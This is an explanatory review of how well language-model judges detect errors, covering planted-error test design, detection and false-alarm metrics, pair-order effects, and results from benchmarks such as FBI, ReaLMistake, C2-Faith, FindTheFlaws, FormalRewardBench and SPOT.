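# Do stronger and reasoning-trained judge models catch more errors?

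## Judge models, planted errors and how detection is measured

A judge model is a language model that grades text, usually the answers of other language models. Its operator writes a prompt containing a question, an answer to that question and instructions about what counts as good. The model replies with a verdict, which can be a score, an acceptance or rejection, or a choice between two answers, and often adds a short explanation. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for "large language model". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of it. Researchers use judge models because human raters are slow and expensive.

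Developers now use judge models' verdicts to rank models on public leaderboards, choose the best of several candidate answers and supply the reward signal when they train new models. An error the judge misses therefore counts as a success in the ranking and earns a reward in training. In 2024, researchers tested popular judge models on the FBI benchmark, a set of good answers with deliberately inserted mistakes. On average, the judges missed more than half of the mistakes. Judge models have since become larger, and many reason at length before they answer. Whether they catch more errors depends on how researchers measure detection.

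### Three formats

In single-answer scoring, the judge receives the question and one answer, and either gives the answer a number, for example from 1 to 5, or accepts or rejects it. This takes little compute, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences between answers and that scores may shift when the judge model changes.

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the instructions allow it. Small differences are easier to see side by side, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 45 pairs per question with ten models to 4,950 with a hundred.

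In reference-guided scoring, the judge also receives an answer that the operator already trusts, so it can compare the response with that answer instead of working out the right one itself. Many open-ended questions have no such reference, which limits the format to tasks like mathematics or factual recall.

The format also determines what counts as a miss. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built the FBI benchmark and used a different rule for each format. In single-answer scoring, they counted a miss when the score stayed the same after they inserted an error. In pairwise comparison, they counted one when the judge failed to prefer the original answer, and in scoring against a reference, when the judge gave the flawed answer full marks. A judge that almost never awards full marks would look nearly perfect under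 the reference rule, whatever it had noticed, so detection figures from different formats are not directly comparable.

### What agreement with human raters leaves out

Much of the early evidence for judge models was their agreement with people. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Later work often reports correlation, a measure of whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) lists 36 judge models that correlate with human scores at 0.80 or above, where 1 is perfect. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 medical studies, with a median of 0.69.

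A judge can correlate highly with human scores and still miss many errors, because correlation depends on the order of the scores and not on their level. A judge that added two points to every human score would correlate perfectly with the humans but pass answers that they had failed.

When errors are rare, a judge's overall accuracy can also hide how many it misses. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would give the right verdict about 91% of the time, while a judge that accepted all the feedback would be right about 92.5% of the time.

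Human ratings can be a poor guide to correctness. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors that read only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge could therefore achieve much of its agreement with such votes without checking any claims. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Judge Reliability Harness* that agreement on small validation samples offers only "limited assurance" about how a judge will behave on realistic variations.

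### How a planted-error test works

In a planted-error test, researchers know which errors are present because they add them. They take a sound answer and make one edit that damages it, such as changing the year 1987 to 1887 or replacing the formula for a circle's area with the one for its circumference. The judge then grades both versions or compares them directly. Because the versions differ only in the edit, a systematic change in the verdict must come from it. The error-detection gap is the difference between the errors present in the test set and the errors that the judge penalises.

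Language models usually write the edits and sometimes get them wrong, so people have to check them. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes described the mistake it was supposed to insert but left it out of the text. Without a check, a judge that correctly found nothing wrong with such a text would have been counted as missing an error. Their reviewers, students familiar with language models, kept an edit as an error only if it deserved a lower score. The reviewers for *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for AI research agents, also confirmed that the original did not already contain the fault at that place. In one of the tests by Dev and colleagues, people had to correct 14 of 16 machine-edited transcripts.

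The test also needs harmless edits, such as a paraphrase or a change of layout, to show whether the judge is reacting to errors or to any change. Of the 2,400 edited answers in the FBI benchmark, 516 are controls of this kind. These edits need checking too, because an edit meant to be harmless can change the meaning. Chen and colleagues tried to pad sentences with empty phrases, but the generating model used ones like "as is well known", which add a claim. Human annotators judged that most of the first batch changed what the sentence asserted.

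A judge that gave every text the same verdict would pass all the controls, so passing them doesn't by itself show that a judge can detect errors. Chen and colleagues tested seven judge models, mostly the lighter versions in their makers' ranges, on whether they could tell if a scientific claim went further than its evidence. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach.

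Planted errors are deliberate, and they may be less subtle than the mistakes models make on their own. A second kind of test therefore uses correctness pairs, which are two answers to the same question, one objectively correct and one objectively incorrect. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) draws both answers from the same model's attempts at a hard question.

### Detection, false alarms and balanced accuracy

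Three measures describe a judge that scores or accepts single answers. The detection rate is the share of incorrect answers that the judge rejects or marks down. The false alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it wrongly rejects or marks down. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound answers accepted:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

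A judge that rejects every answer has a detection rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A judge that accepts every answer also scores 0.5, as does one that rejects at random, on average. Papers use different names for the detection rate. Jain and colleagues call it the true negative rate because they treat a valid answer as the "positive" case, while studies that treat a violation as positive call it sensitivity or recall.

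Suppose two judges each grade 100 sound and 100 flawed answers. The strict judge rejects 90 of the flawed answers and 30 of the sound ones. The lenient judge rejects 62 of the flawed answers and 2 of the sound ones.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers rejected | 90 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Sound answers rejected | 30 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Detection rate | 0.90 | 0.62 |
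| False alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80 | (0.62 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.80 |
| Share of rejections that are right if 1% of answers are flawed | 3% | 24% |

Each judge gives 160 correct verdicts out of 200, although the strict judge looks far better on detection alone. Real judges differ in the same way. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with simulated patient files. The open model gpt-oss 120B caught 96% of them with a false-alarm rate of 14%, and Gemma 3 27B caught 85% with a rate of 3%. Both models have a balanced accuracy of 0.91.

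Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for this measure because, unlike plain accuracy, it does not depend on how common errors are in the test set. They also show that when a judge measures the error rates of two models, the difference it reports is the true difference multiplied by a factor equal to the judge's detection rate minus its false alarm rate. That factor is 0.6 for both judges in the table. If two models truly err on 10% and 20% of questions, the strict judge would report error rates of 36% and 42%, and the lenient judge 8% and 14%. Both would shrink the ten-point gap to six points and get the error rates themselves wrong.

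Two judges with equal balanced accuracy can suit different uses. Most of the strict judge's warnings are false when errors are rare, as the last row of the table shows, but the lenient judge may be unacceptable if a missed error is dangerous. The two can also differ in how sharply they separate good cases from bad ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains how signal detection theory splits performance into sensitivity, which is how far apart the evidence for the two kinds of case lies, and the criterion, which is how much evidence is enough to trigger a report. The usual formula for sensitivity is d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. It gives about 1.8 for the strict judge and 2.4 for the lenient one.

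An operator can move the criterion by telling a judge to be harsher. Detections and false alarms both rise, but the judge gets no better at telling flawed answers from sound ones. It is fairer to fix the false alarm rate and then compare detections. Chen and colleagues came close to this. They asked every judge for a graded score and chose the cut-off themselves, so that each of the seven judges raised no false alarm on at least 90% of harmless edits.

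### Pairs shown in both orders

In pairwise comparisons, judge models often favour whichever answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers and then swapped their order, GPT-4 kept its preference in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Many later tests therefore present each pair in both orders and report swap-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs the judge gets right when contradictory verdicts count as wrong. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes evaluation in both orders as standard practice.

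Under this rule, the score expected by chance depends on how the judge guesses. A judge that guesses at random, separately for each order, has a 25% chance (½ × ½) of being right both times. A judge that follows a feature unrelated to correctness, such as which answer contains more commas, picks the same answer in both orders and is right on half the pairs, so it scores 50%. A judge that always chooses the first answer changes its choice when the order is swapped, so it scores 0.

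| Way of guessing | Average over the two orders | Swap-consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coin flip in each order | 50% | 25% |
| Guess that ignores order | 50% | 50% |
| Always the first answer | 50% | 0% |

The middle column shows why the scoring rule matters. *JudgeSense* (2026) balances the two orders but does not require consistency between them, so a judge that always picks the first option scores 50%. Ties also change the baseline, and *mimeo* (2026) notes that chance agreement then depends on how often a judge declares them. Tan and colleagues count a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. Under that rule, a judge that guesses independently in each order and calls a tie with probability t scores (1 + 2t − 3t²)/4 on average, which peaks at one third when t is one third.

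The 50% line that Tan and colleagues draw for random guessing thus fits a judge whose guesses ignore order. A judge below it may still be doing better than coin flips. A judge could also climb from 25% to 50% purely by becoming consistent, which complicates claims of progress. Developers do train for consistency. *J4R* (2025) presents a method that rewards judges during training and groups the two orders of a pair together so that the judge learns to ignore position. The judge's accuracy rose as well, but readers need both the accuracy and consistency figures to tell how much of a gain reflects better checking.

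### Four ways to strengthen a judge

The simplest way to strengthen a judge is to switch to a larger or newer model and keep the same instructions. Another is to have the model reason for longer before its verdict, often by turning up a provider's setting. A model can also be trained to judge, using human preferences, a stronger model's verdicts or rewards for correct verdicts. A panel combines several judges, or several runs of one judge, through a vote, a veto or a debate. A "reasoning judge" is any judge that writes an extended chain of reasoning before its verdict, whether through a general thinking mode or through training for judging. These four methods overlap, since a newer model often reasons for longer too, and a comparison that changes both cannot show which one helped.

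They also act on different steps of the work. A judge must first receive the material that shows the error. Ghafouri's agents sometimes skipped a required laboratory check without any change to their final answer, so a judge that sees only the answer cannot detect the omission. Next, the judge must check the answer correctly. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 endorsed a wrong answer to an elementary mathematics problem that it could solve when asked separately. The judge must then give enough weight to what it noticed. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts on faulty records and found nine in which the judge's explanation noted that a reported value contradicted the patient's file. A panel also needs a rule for combining verdicts, and a rule that requires only a few objections for rejection can raise both detections and false alarms.

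To close the error-detection gap, judges would have to catch more errors of every kind without raising more false alarms. Their average detection rate can rise even if they keep missing one kind of error. On average, Ghafouri's six judges caught 99% of the planted errors in units of measurement, but 49% of the cases in which the agent misreported a value from the patient's record.

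## The gap measured in 2024

Two datasets from the first half of 2024 provide the baseline for later judges. ReaLMistake, released in April, contains mistakes that models made on their own. Doddapaneni and colleagues released the FBI benchmark in June.

### How the FBI benchmark works

Doddapaneni and colleagues used 500 prompts, some from public test sets and some they wrote themselves. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, answered each prompt and later inserted the errors into those answers. The researchers checked a quarter of the original answers and found them largely correct. An occasional flaw in an original matters little, because the test measures only whether the damaged version scores lower.

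The 1,884 faulty answers cover four abilities and 22 kinds of error.

| Ability | Faulty answers | Kinds of error |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 528 | Grammar, spelling, consistency, chronology, coherence, vagueness |
| Factual accuracy | 483 | Wrong name, wrong number, reversed fact, added falsehood, similar but wrong fact, missing fact |
| Instruction following | 379 | Doing too little, doing too much, ignoring the format, wrong order, mistaken assumptions |
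| Reasoning | 494 | Miscalculation, miscopied number, wrong final answer, wrong unit, wrong formula |

The seventeen students vetted the edits with a tool that highlighted the differences between the two versions, and they repaired edits that had gone wrong. Some of the 516 harmless edits were changes that the students had judged not to be errors. The rest were paraphrases by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people checked a sample of them.

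The five judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's open model Llama-3-70B, and Prometheus 2, an open model trained specifically for judging. The study tested GPT-4-Turbo with every format and prompt. It tested the other judges with only the most promising ones, and Claude 3 Opus with only one because of its cost.

### What the judges missed

The plainest test gave the judge a question and one answer, and asked for an explanation followed by a score. These are the shares of errors that left the score unchanged:

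| Judge | Long-form | Factual | Instructions | Reasoning | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61% | 73% | 54% | 41% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74% | 84% | 75% | 47% | 69% |
| Llama-3-70B | 77% | 87% | 74% | 65% | 76% |

The last column and the Llama-3-70B row are calculated from the paper's counts of detected and undetected errors, because some of its published percentages for Llama-3-70B exceed 100%.

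Each of the four judges missed a smaller share of errors in reasoning than in any other category. Doddapaneni and colleagues did not test why, but GPT-4-Turbo's results for each kind of error suggest two causes. First, the judge can often check a reasoning step against the question or redo it. GPT-4-Turbo missed 14% of errors where an answer miscopied a number from the question, but 59% of wrong numbers in factual answers, where it had to recall the correct number.

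The second likely cause is how much damage the error does. A wrong formula usually ruins an answer, but an answer with a misspelt word is still useful. GPT-4-Turbo missed 80% of the spelling errors, but only 10% of the edits that made a text incoherent. Even when it could compare the answers with the originals, it gave a score of 9 out of 10 to 72 of the 100 misspelt answers, while 131 of the 149 answers with miscalculations scored below 8. Some of the missed spelling errors may therefore be ones that the judge treated as too minor to lower the score.

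Neither cause explains every result. GPT-4-Turbo missed 44% of the cases in which a wrong final answer followed correct working, even though the text contained the contradiction. It may have given credit for the working. It also missed 85% of the edits that added a mistaken assumption about the instruction.

GPT-4-Turbo also missed many errors when it saw both versions side by side. Asked to pick the better answer and explain its choice, it failed to pick the original in 77% of the long-form pairs, 46% of the factual pairs, 67% of the instruction pairs and 35% of the reasoning pairs. Its verdict changed with the order of the answers in about a third of all pairs, and each of these counted as a miss. In the 81 pairs where the error was a mistaken assumption, it preferred the faulty answer in both orders 43 times and the original only 4 times. Using those verdicts as a training reward would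 have taught a model to make such assumptions.

### Detection and strictness

The harmless edits show how much of a judge's detection rate comes from strictness. When GPT-4-Turbo gave only a score, it caught 42% of the errors, and its score changed on 17% of the harmless edits. When it had to write an explanation first, those figures rose to 51% and 29%. With a rubric, a written description of what each score means, they fell to 33% and 4%. If every changed score on a harmless edit counts as a false alarm, balanced accuracy stays between 0.61 and 0.64 across the three prompts, so the choice of prompt mainly changed how readily the judge marked answers down.

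The effect was larger when the judges also received the original answer as a reference and were counted as missing an error only if they gave full marks. A false alarm here means giving less than full marks to an answer with a harmless edit.

| Judge with a reference answer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 87% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 67% | 0.60 |
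| GPT-4-Turbo | 79% | 37% | 0.71 |
| Prometheus 2 | 56% | 62% | 0.47 |

Llama-3-70B had the highest detection rate in the study, at 97%, but it gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless edits. Doddapaneni and colleagues read some of its verdicts and found that it rarely gave a perfect score even to very good answers. Without a reference, the same model missed about three-quarters of the errors. Its detection rate is therefore weak evidence that it had found the errors.

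GPT-4-Turbo has the highest balanced accuracy in the table, although it catches fewer errors than Llama-3-70B or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Prometheus 2 gave full marks to 44% of the faulty answers and 38% of the harmless edits. Its training as a judge gave it no visible advantage here, though the difference does not prove that errors raised its scores, because the two groups contain different answers.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) built its own set of altered answers but used a reference-based judge because the FBI study had found that format the most reliable. The FBI figures support this choice for GPT-4-Turbo, but for the stricter judges much of the apparent benefit of references came from the full-marks rule.

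### Errors that the judge mentioned but did not penalise

Doddapaneni and colleagues checked how often GPT-4-Turbo's explanations mentioned an error that it did not penalise in the score. They took its explanations for the unpenalised errors and used a cheaper model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to judge whether each explanation reported any mistake.

The scores alone caught 966 of the 1,884 errors. Counting the explanations added 140, which raised the detection rate from 51% to 59%. In roughly 760 cases, neither the score nor the explanation gave any sign of the error. So most of the misses in this test happened before the weighing step. The judge either did not notice the error or noticed it and wrote nothing about it.

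Even the 140 may be too high, because GPT-3.5-Turbo looked for any reported mistake and could count a complaint about something other than the planted error. The researchers also didn't publish the same count for harmless edits, which would show how often the explanations contain complaints about sound answers.

Among errors that did not lower the score, the share that the judge had noticed varied with the prompt. In another version of the prompt, the judge had to score one named quality, which for factual questions was whether the answer contained made-up content. With that version, GPT-4-Turbo left the score unchanged on 356 factual errors, but its explanations reported a mistake in 111 of those cases, or 31%. With the plainer prompt, they did so in 21 of 260 cases, or 8%.

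### ReaLMistake and errors that models make on their own

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* that artificial mistakes cannot test error detection under realistic conditions. Their dataset, ReaLMistake, therefore collects real mistakes made by GPT-4 and Meta's older Llama 2 70B.

Natural errors are harder to collect, because the tasks must be difficult for a strong model but easy enough for people to mark with confidence. The researchers chose three tasks. In the first, the model writes a maths word problem that meets several requirements, then solves it. In the second, it checks every part of a claim against supplied evidence. In the third, it decides whether a factual question is answerable or contains a false detail. The tasks have inputs of a few hundred words and require only school mathematics and knowledge found in Wikipedia,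 yet about 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama 2's contained an error.

Fourteen academics and graduate students labelled the responses, spending about six minutes on each. A second person verified each label. The team dropped the 3.8% of cases that involved a subjective decision or a fault outside its four criteria: correct reasoning, following instructions, faithfulness to the supplied text and factual accuracy.

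Twelve models then judged whether each response contained an error. For each model, the paper reports the detection rate and the precision (the share of the model's rejections that are correct). These two figures and the share of faulty responses give an approximate false alarm rate. Each cell below gives the detection rate on GPT-4's responses, then the approximate false alarm rate. The human column gives only the detection rate, on a sample of 35 responses per task.

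| Task | GPT-4 (January 2024) | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing maths problems | 60% / 12% | 36% / 3% | 75% / 46% | 82% |
| Checking claims against evidence | 12% / 1% | 39% / 18% | 83% / 85% | 96% |
| Recognising unanswerable questions | 13% / 3% | 26% / 14% | 79% / 69% | 86% |

GPT-4 was nearly always right when it rejected a response, but on two of the tasks it accepted almost nine in ten faulty responses. Llama 2 70B caught far more errors by rejecting most responses. On the claim-checking task, it rejected sound responses about as often as faulty ones, so its verdicts barely helped to tell them apart.

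This pattern held across the twelve judges. Models that ranked higher on a public leaderboard based on human votes had higher precision and lower detection rates. In early 2024, switching to a stronger judge mainly reduced false alarms and could increase missed errors.

As in the FBI benchmark, GPT-4 did better on mathematics than on facts. It missed 88% of the errors in the claim-checking task, even though that task supplied the evidence. Having the relevant text is therefore not enough. The judge also has to compare it with the response piece by piece, and may be less likely to do so when the response sounds thorough.

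Detection rates also depended on which model had made the errors. On Llama 2's responses, the same GPT-4 judge caught 87%, 55% and 62% of the errors on the three tasks. Llama 2's errors may have been more obvious, or GPT-4 may have been prone to accept mistakes like its own. The weaker model's errors were not easier for every judge, however. Claude 3 Opus's detection rate on the maths task was twice as high for Llama 2's responses as for GPT-4's, but its rate was lower on the other two tasks.

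Kamoi and colleagues also tried some simple remedies. Listing the "error" option first, or asking the judge to detect errors instead of assessing validity, raised the average detection rate by roughly 16 to 27 percentage points but had little effect on the strongest models. Neither running the same judge five times nor giving it step-by-step instructions consistently helped. A majority vote among three open models caught 25% of GPT-4's errors in the maths task. Llama 2 70B, one of the three, caught 75% on its own, but the other two usually accepted the responses and outvoted it.

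The researchers then read a sample of the judges' explanations and found that open models often gave faulty reasons even when their verdict was right. In both datasets, a judge that rejects a flawed answer for the wrong reason still counts as having detected the error. The detection rates are therefore best read as the share of bad answers that judges rejected, which may be larger than the share of errors they found.

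### No direct rerun with newer models

Both datasets are public, but no one appears to have published a rerun of either with judge models from 2025 or 2026. The closest successor is *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two of the FBI researchers. It applied the same design to tasks involving images, with judges such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and again found that explanations added little to the scores. Because the errors and tasks are new, its results can't be used to measure how much judges have improved since GPT-4-Turbo.

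Without a rerun of the 2024 test on newer models, any comparison between the 2024 figures and later ones mixes changes in the judges with changes in the errors, the prompts and the rule for counting a miss. A rerun would also be imperfect, because newer models may have seen the public test items during training.

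## Planted errors put to newer models

Since 2024, researchers have tested newer judges on newly planted errors. Depending on the test, the judge checks a single step of reasoning, a whole solution, or a scientific paper in which the error could be anywhere. Newer judges catch most errors when they are directed to one step. As the text they must search gets longer, they miss more errors, raise more false alarms, or both.

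### One altered step in a chain of reasoning

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) gave the same judges the same errors in two ways, which shows the effect of a wider search. They selected 450 worked solutions to competition mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. The median solution had 13 steps. A language model then rewrote one step in each solution so that it no longer followed from the step before, for instance by reversing an inequality or misapplying a rule. The altered step was always in the middle of the solution, so a judge could not find it by checking only the beginning and the end.

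The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, its small reasoning model o4-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.1. In the narrow task, the judge received the solution up to a given step and assessed whether that step followed. In the wide task, it received the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step or report none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the unaltered solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | One step: detection / false alarms | Whole solution: detection / false alarms | Whole solution: exact step named |
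|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% / 11% | 89% / 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% / 30% | 88% / 49% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% / 10% | 94% / 40% | 68% |

In the narrow task, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors but also raised almost three times as many false alarms as the other two. Its balanced accuracy was 0.83, compared with 0.86 for GPT-4.1 and 0.91 for o4-mini. The o4-mini model was better at checking than GPT-4.1, because it caught nine percentage points more of the errors without raising more false alarms.

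In the wide task, detection rates stayed close to 90%, but the judges also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the correct solutions. Balanced accuracy fell to between 0.67 and 0.77. In many of the detections, the judges named the wrong step, and they tended to pick one before the altered step. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges settle on the first step that looks suspicious instead of reading on.

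A longer text gives a judge more chances to object wrongly. If o4-mini wrongly rejected each step 10% of the time, independently of the others, it would reject about three-quarters of correct 13-step solutions. It rejected 40%, so either it objected less readily when it read the whole solution, or it tended to make several mistakes in the same solution.

All three judges caught about 80% of the altered steps in the narrow task. Mittal and Arike estimate that together the judges could catch more than 98%, leaving fewer than nine edits that all three missed. These edits were typically in ordinary language, remained plausible and made no symbols visibly inconsistent. The edits that o4-mini missed were similar. It caught 93% to 95% of the edits that swapped a number or an operator, but 81% of the 37 edits that reworded a step more heavily. The steps it wrongly accepted contained fewer mathematical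 symbols and more phrases such as "let", "substitute" and "just need".

A judge can recompute a number, but it has less to recompute in a sentence that announces the next step. When o4-mini accepted a faulty step, it tended to assert in its explanation that the step was valid, without testing it. However, the edits varied in quality, and some that every judge missed may have been too mild to count as errors.

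### Steps that are missing

Mittal and Arike also used the same 450 solutions to test how judges handle omissions. They randomly deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate the completeness of what remained on a scale from 0 to 4. For comparison, they gave GPT-4.1 the original solution and the list of deleted steps and had it produce reference scores.

When 70% of the middle steps were removed, the reference scores averaged 2.2. Without seeing the original solutions, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini averaged 2.9, and DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 3.3. Each judge gave at least 3 points to more than half of these solutions. The judges also ranked solutions poorly, with a correlation to the reference scores of at most 0.33. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the correlation was close to zero when only a tenth of the steps were missing.

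The judge can test an altered step directly, but when a step is deleted it has to work out what should have been there, and a solution with gaps can still read smoothly. The size of the effect is uncertain because a language model set the reference scores, and a five-point scale leaves little room to mark down a small gap. Every solution in this task had steps missing, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the judge's leniency.

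### Flaws that experts wrote or marked

A model that plants errors may produce ones that other models find easy to spot. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) relied more on human experts. Its five datasets contain long solutions that experts either confirmed as correct or marked as flawed, noting where or why. Some flaws are mistakes that models made on their own, others were planted, and experts wrote the flawed solutions for one set of graduate-level science questions.

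The judge had to label each solution correct or incorrect and describe any error. Recchia and colleagues scored the label and the description separately, and used a Claude model to check whether the judge's description matched the expert's. The table gives detection and false alarm rates for five of the eight models, which date from late 2024 and early 2025.

| Judge | Medical questions (222 solutions) | Graduate science (382) | Problems applying theorems (190) |
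|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% / 0% | 68% / 46% | 85% / 35% |
| GPT-4o | 48% / 2% | 75% / 34% | 82% / 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% / 6% | 96% / 62% | 94% / 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% / 5% | 92% / 42% | 95% / 32% |
| o3-mini | 78% / 0% | 96% / 45% | 99% / 23% |

Whether models that caught more errors also raised more false alarms depended on the subject. On the medical questions, o3-mini caught three times as many flawed answers as Llama 3.3 70B, and neither rejected any sound ones. On the theorem problems, o3-mini had both the highest detection rate and the lowest false alarm rate. There was a trade-off on the science questions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini both caught 96% of the flawed solutions but rejected 62% and 45% of the correct ones, respectively. GPT-4o caught fewer flaws and raised fewer false alarms than either.

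OpenAI's larger reasoning model o3 did better than all of these on the science questions. Recchia and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.80 for o3, compared with 0.70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The F1 score combines the share of sound solutions that the judge accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are sound.

Judges described the right error less often than they rejected the flawed solution. GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed science solutions, but its description of the error matched the expert's in 41%. The best model's descriptions matched in 69% of the science solutions, 80% of the medical ones and 87% of the theorem problems. A judge probably can't match the expert every time, because people can describe the same error in different ways. When Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the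 expert's in only 79% of the science cases and 91% of the theorem cases.

The judges struggled most with faulty reasoning that reaches a correct conclusion. In one subset, each argument correctly judges whether a computer program solves a task but misdescribes the program's faults. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these arguments, and human experts did so in 26%. The low human figure suggests that some of the cases are ambiguous. These arguments also lack a wrong conclusion, which would give a judge a reason to recheck the reasoning.

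### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for formal mathematical proofs, and its checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) used it to build *FormalRewardBench*, a set of 250 pairs of proofs. Each pair has one valid and one invalid proof of the same olympiad-level statement. The checker can already tell these apart, but it gives only a pass or a fail, and the researchers wanted judges that could reward partial progress in training. The benefit for measuring error detection is that the labels are almost free of doubt.

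Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the invalid proofs using five strategies, with 50 pairs for each. It made a tiny change to a valid proof, added comments defending a failed proof, wrote a Python program instead of a proof, included errors typical of language models, or wrote a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails. Except for the Python programs, every invalid proof had to be readable as Lean code and fail the checker for a reason more serious than a typo.

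The table gives swap-consistent accuracy. Selene-1-70B and CompassJudger-14B are open models trained for judging.

| Strategy | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny change | 46% | 26% | 44% | 28% |
| Misleading comments | 52% | 40% | 44% | 34% |
| Python instead of proof | 72% | 38% | 96% | 100% |
| Typical model errors | 50% | 46% | 18% | 12% |
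| Long invalid proof | 60% | 36% | 20% | 2% |

Tiny changes were the hardest for both general-purpose models. Such a change might replace one variable or swap two similar assumptions, so to catch it the judge has to track what each name refers to at that point in the proof. Claude Opus 4.5 also failed about half the time on typical model errors and misleading comments. The two trained judges almost always rejected the Python programs, which requires only recognising the wrong language. They did very badly on long invalid proofs, where CompassJudger-14B got one pair out of 50 right.

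These scores look worse than the judges' single verdicts. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the valid proof 85% of the time when it came first and 70% when it came second. GPT-5.2 did so 70% and 59% of the time. If the two verdicts on a pair were independent, both would be correct 59% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 41% for GPT-5.2, close to the 60% and 40% that Ulusan and colleagues report over all pairs. The verdicts therefore seem more like noisy guesses that lean towards the valid proof than reliable judgments on some pairs and failures on the rest.

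A judge must choose one of the two proofs, so it cannot improve its score here by being strict. The trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms therefore does not affect the results. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the errors it later judged, which could have made them easier or harder for it to catch than for other models.

### Errors somewhere in a scientific paper

Searching a full paper for errors is harder than checking a short answer because the judge does not know what kind of error to look for, and a paper contains hundreds of statements that could be wrong. With that many statements, a false alarm rate that is harmless for a single answer can make a report on the whole paper nearly useless. Suppose one of 200 statements is false, and a judge catches a false statement 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones. It will raise about two false alarms per paper,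 and fewer than a third of its flags will be right. If it wrongly flags 5% of the true statements, it will raise about ten false alarms, and about 8% of its flags will be right.

The evidence against a statement may also be many pages away, and papers often leave out steps that readers can fill in. The model o3 reported a contradiction in one chemistry paper between an acid concentration of at most 0.016 and another of 0.2. The lower figure was for the final mixture and the higher one for the acid before mixing, but the authors left out the calculation that connects them.

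That example comes from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the SPOT dataset. SPOT contains 83 papers from ten fields, with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged, rather than planted ones. Each error was serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The papers average about 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 18 images. A model had to list every error it found, and an answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right location and described the acknowledged problem.

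| Judge | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 6% | 3% |

The most successful judge thus raised about 15 wrong flags for every right one. Some of the wrong flags could have pointed to real errors that nobody had recorded. When Son and colleagues asked experts to examine the flags from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two papers, the experts found only one such error, a wrong unit. In the mathematics paper, both models criticised only the section that the recorded error did not affect.

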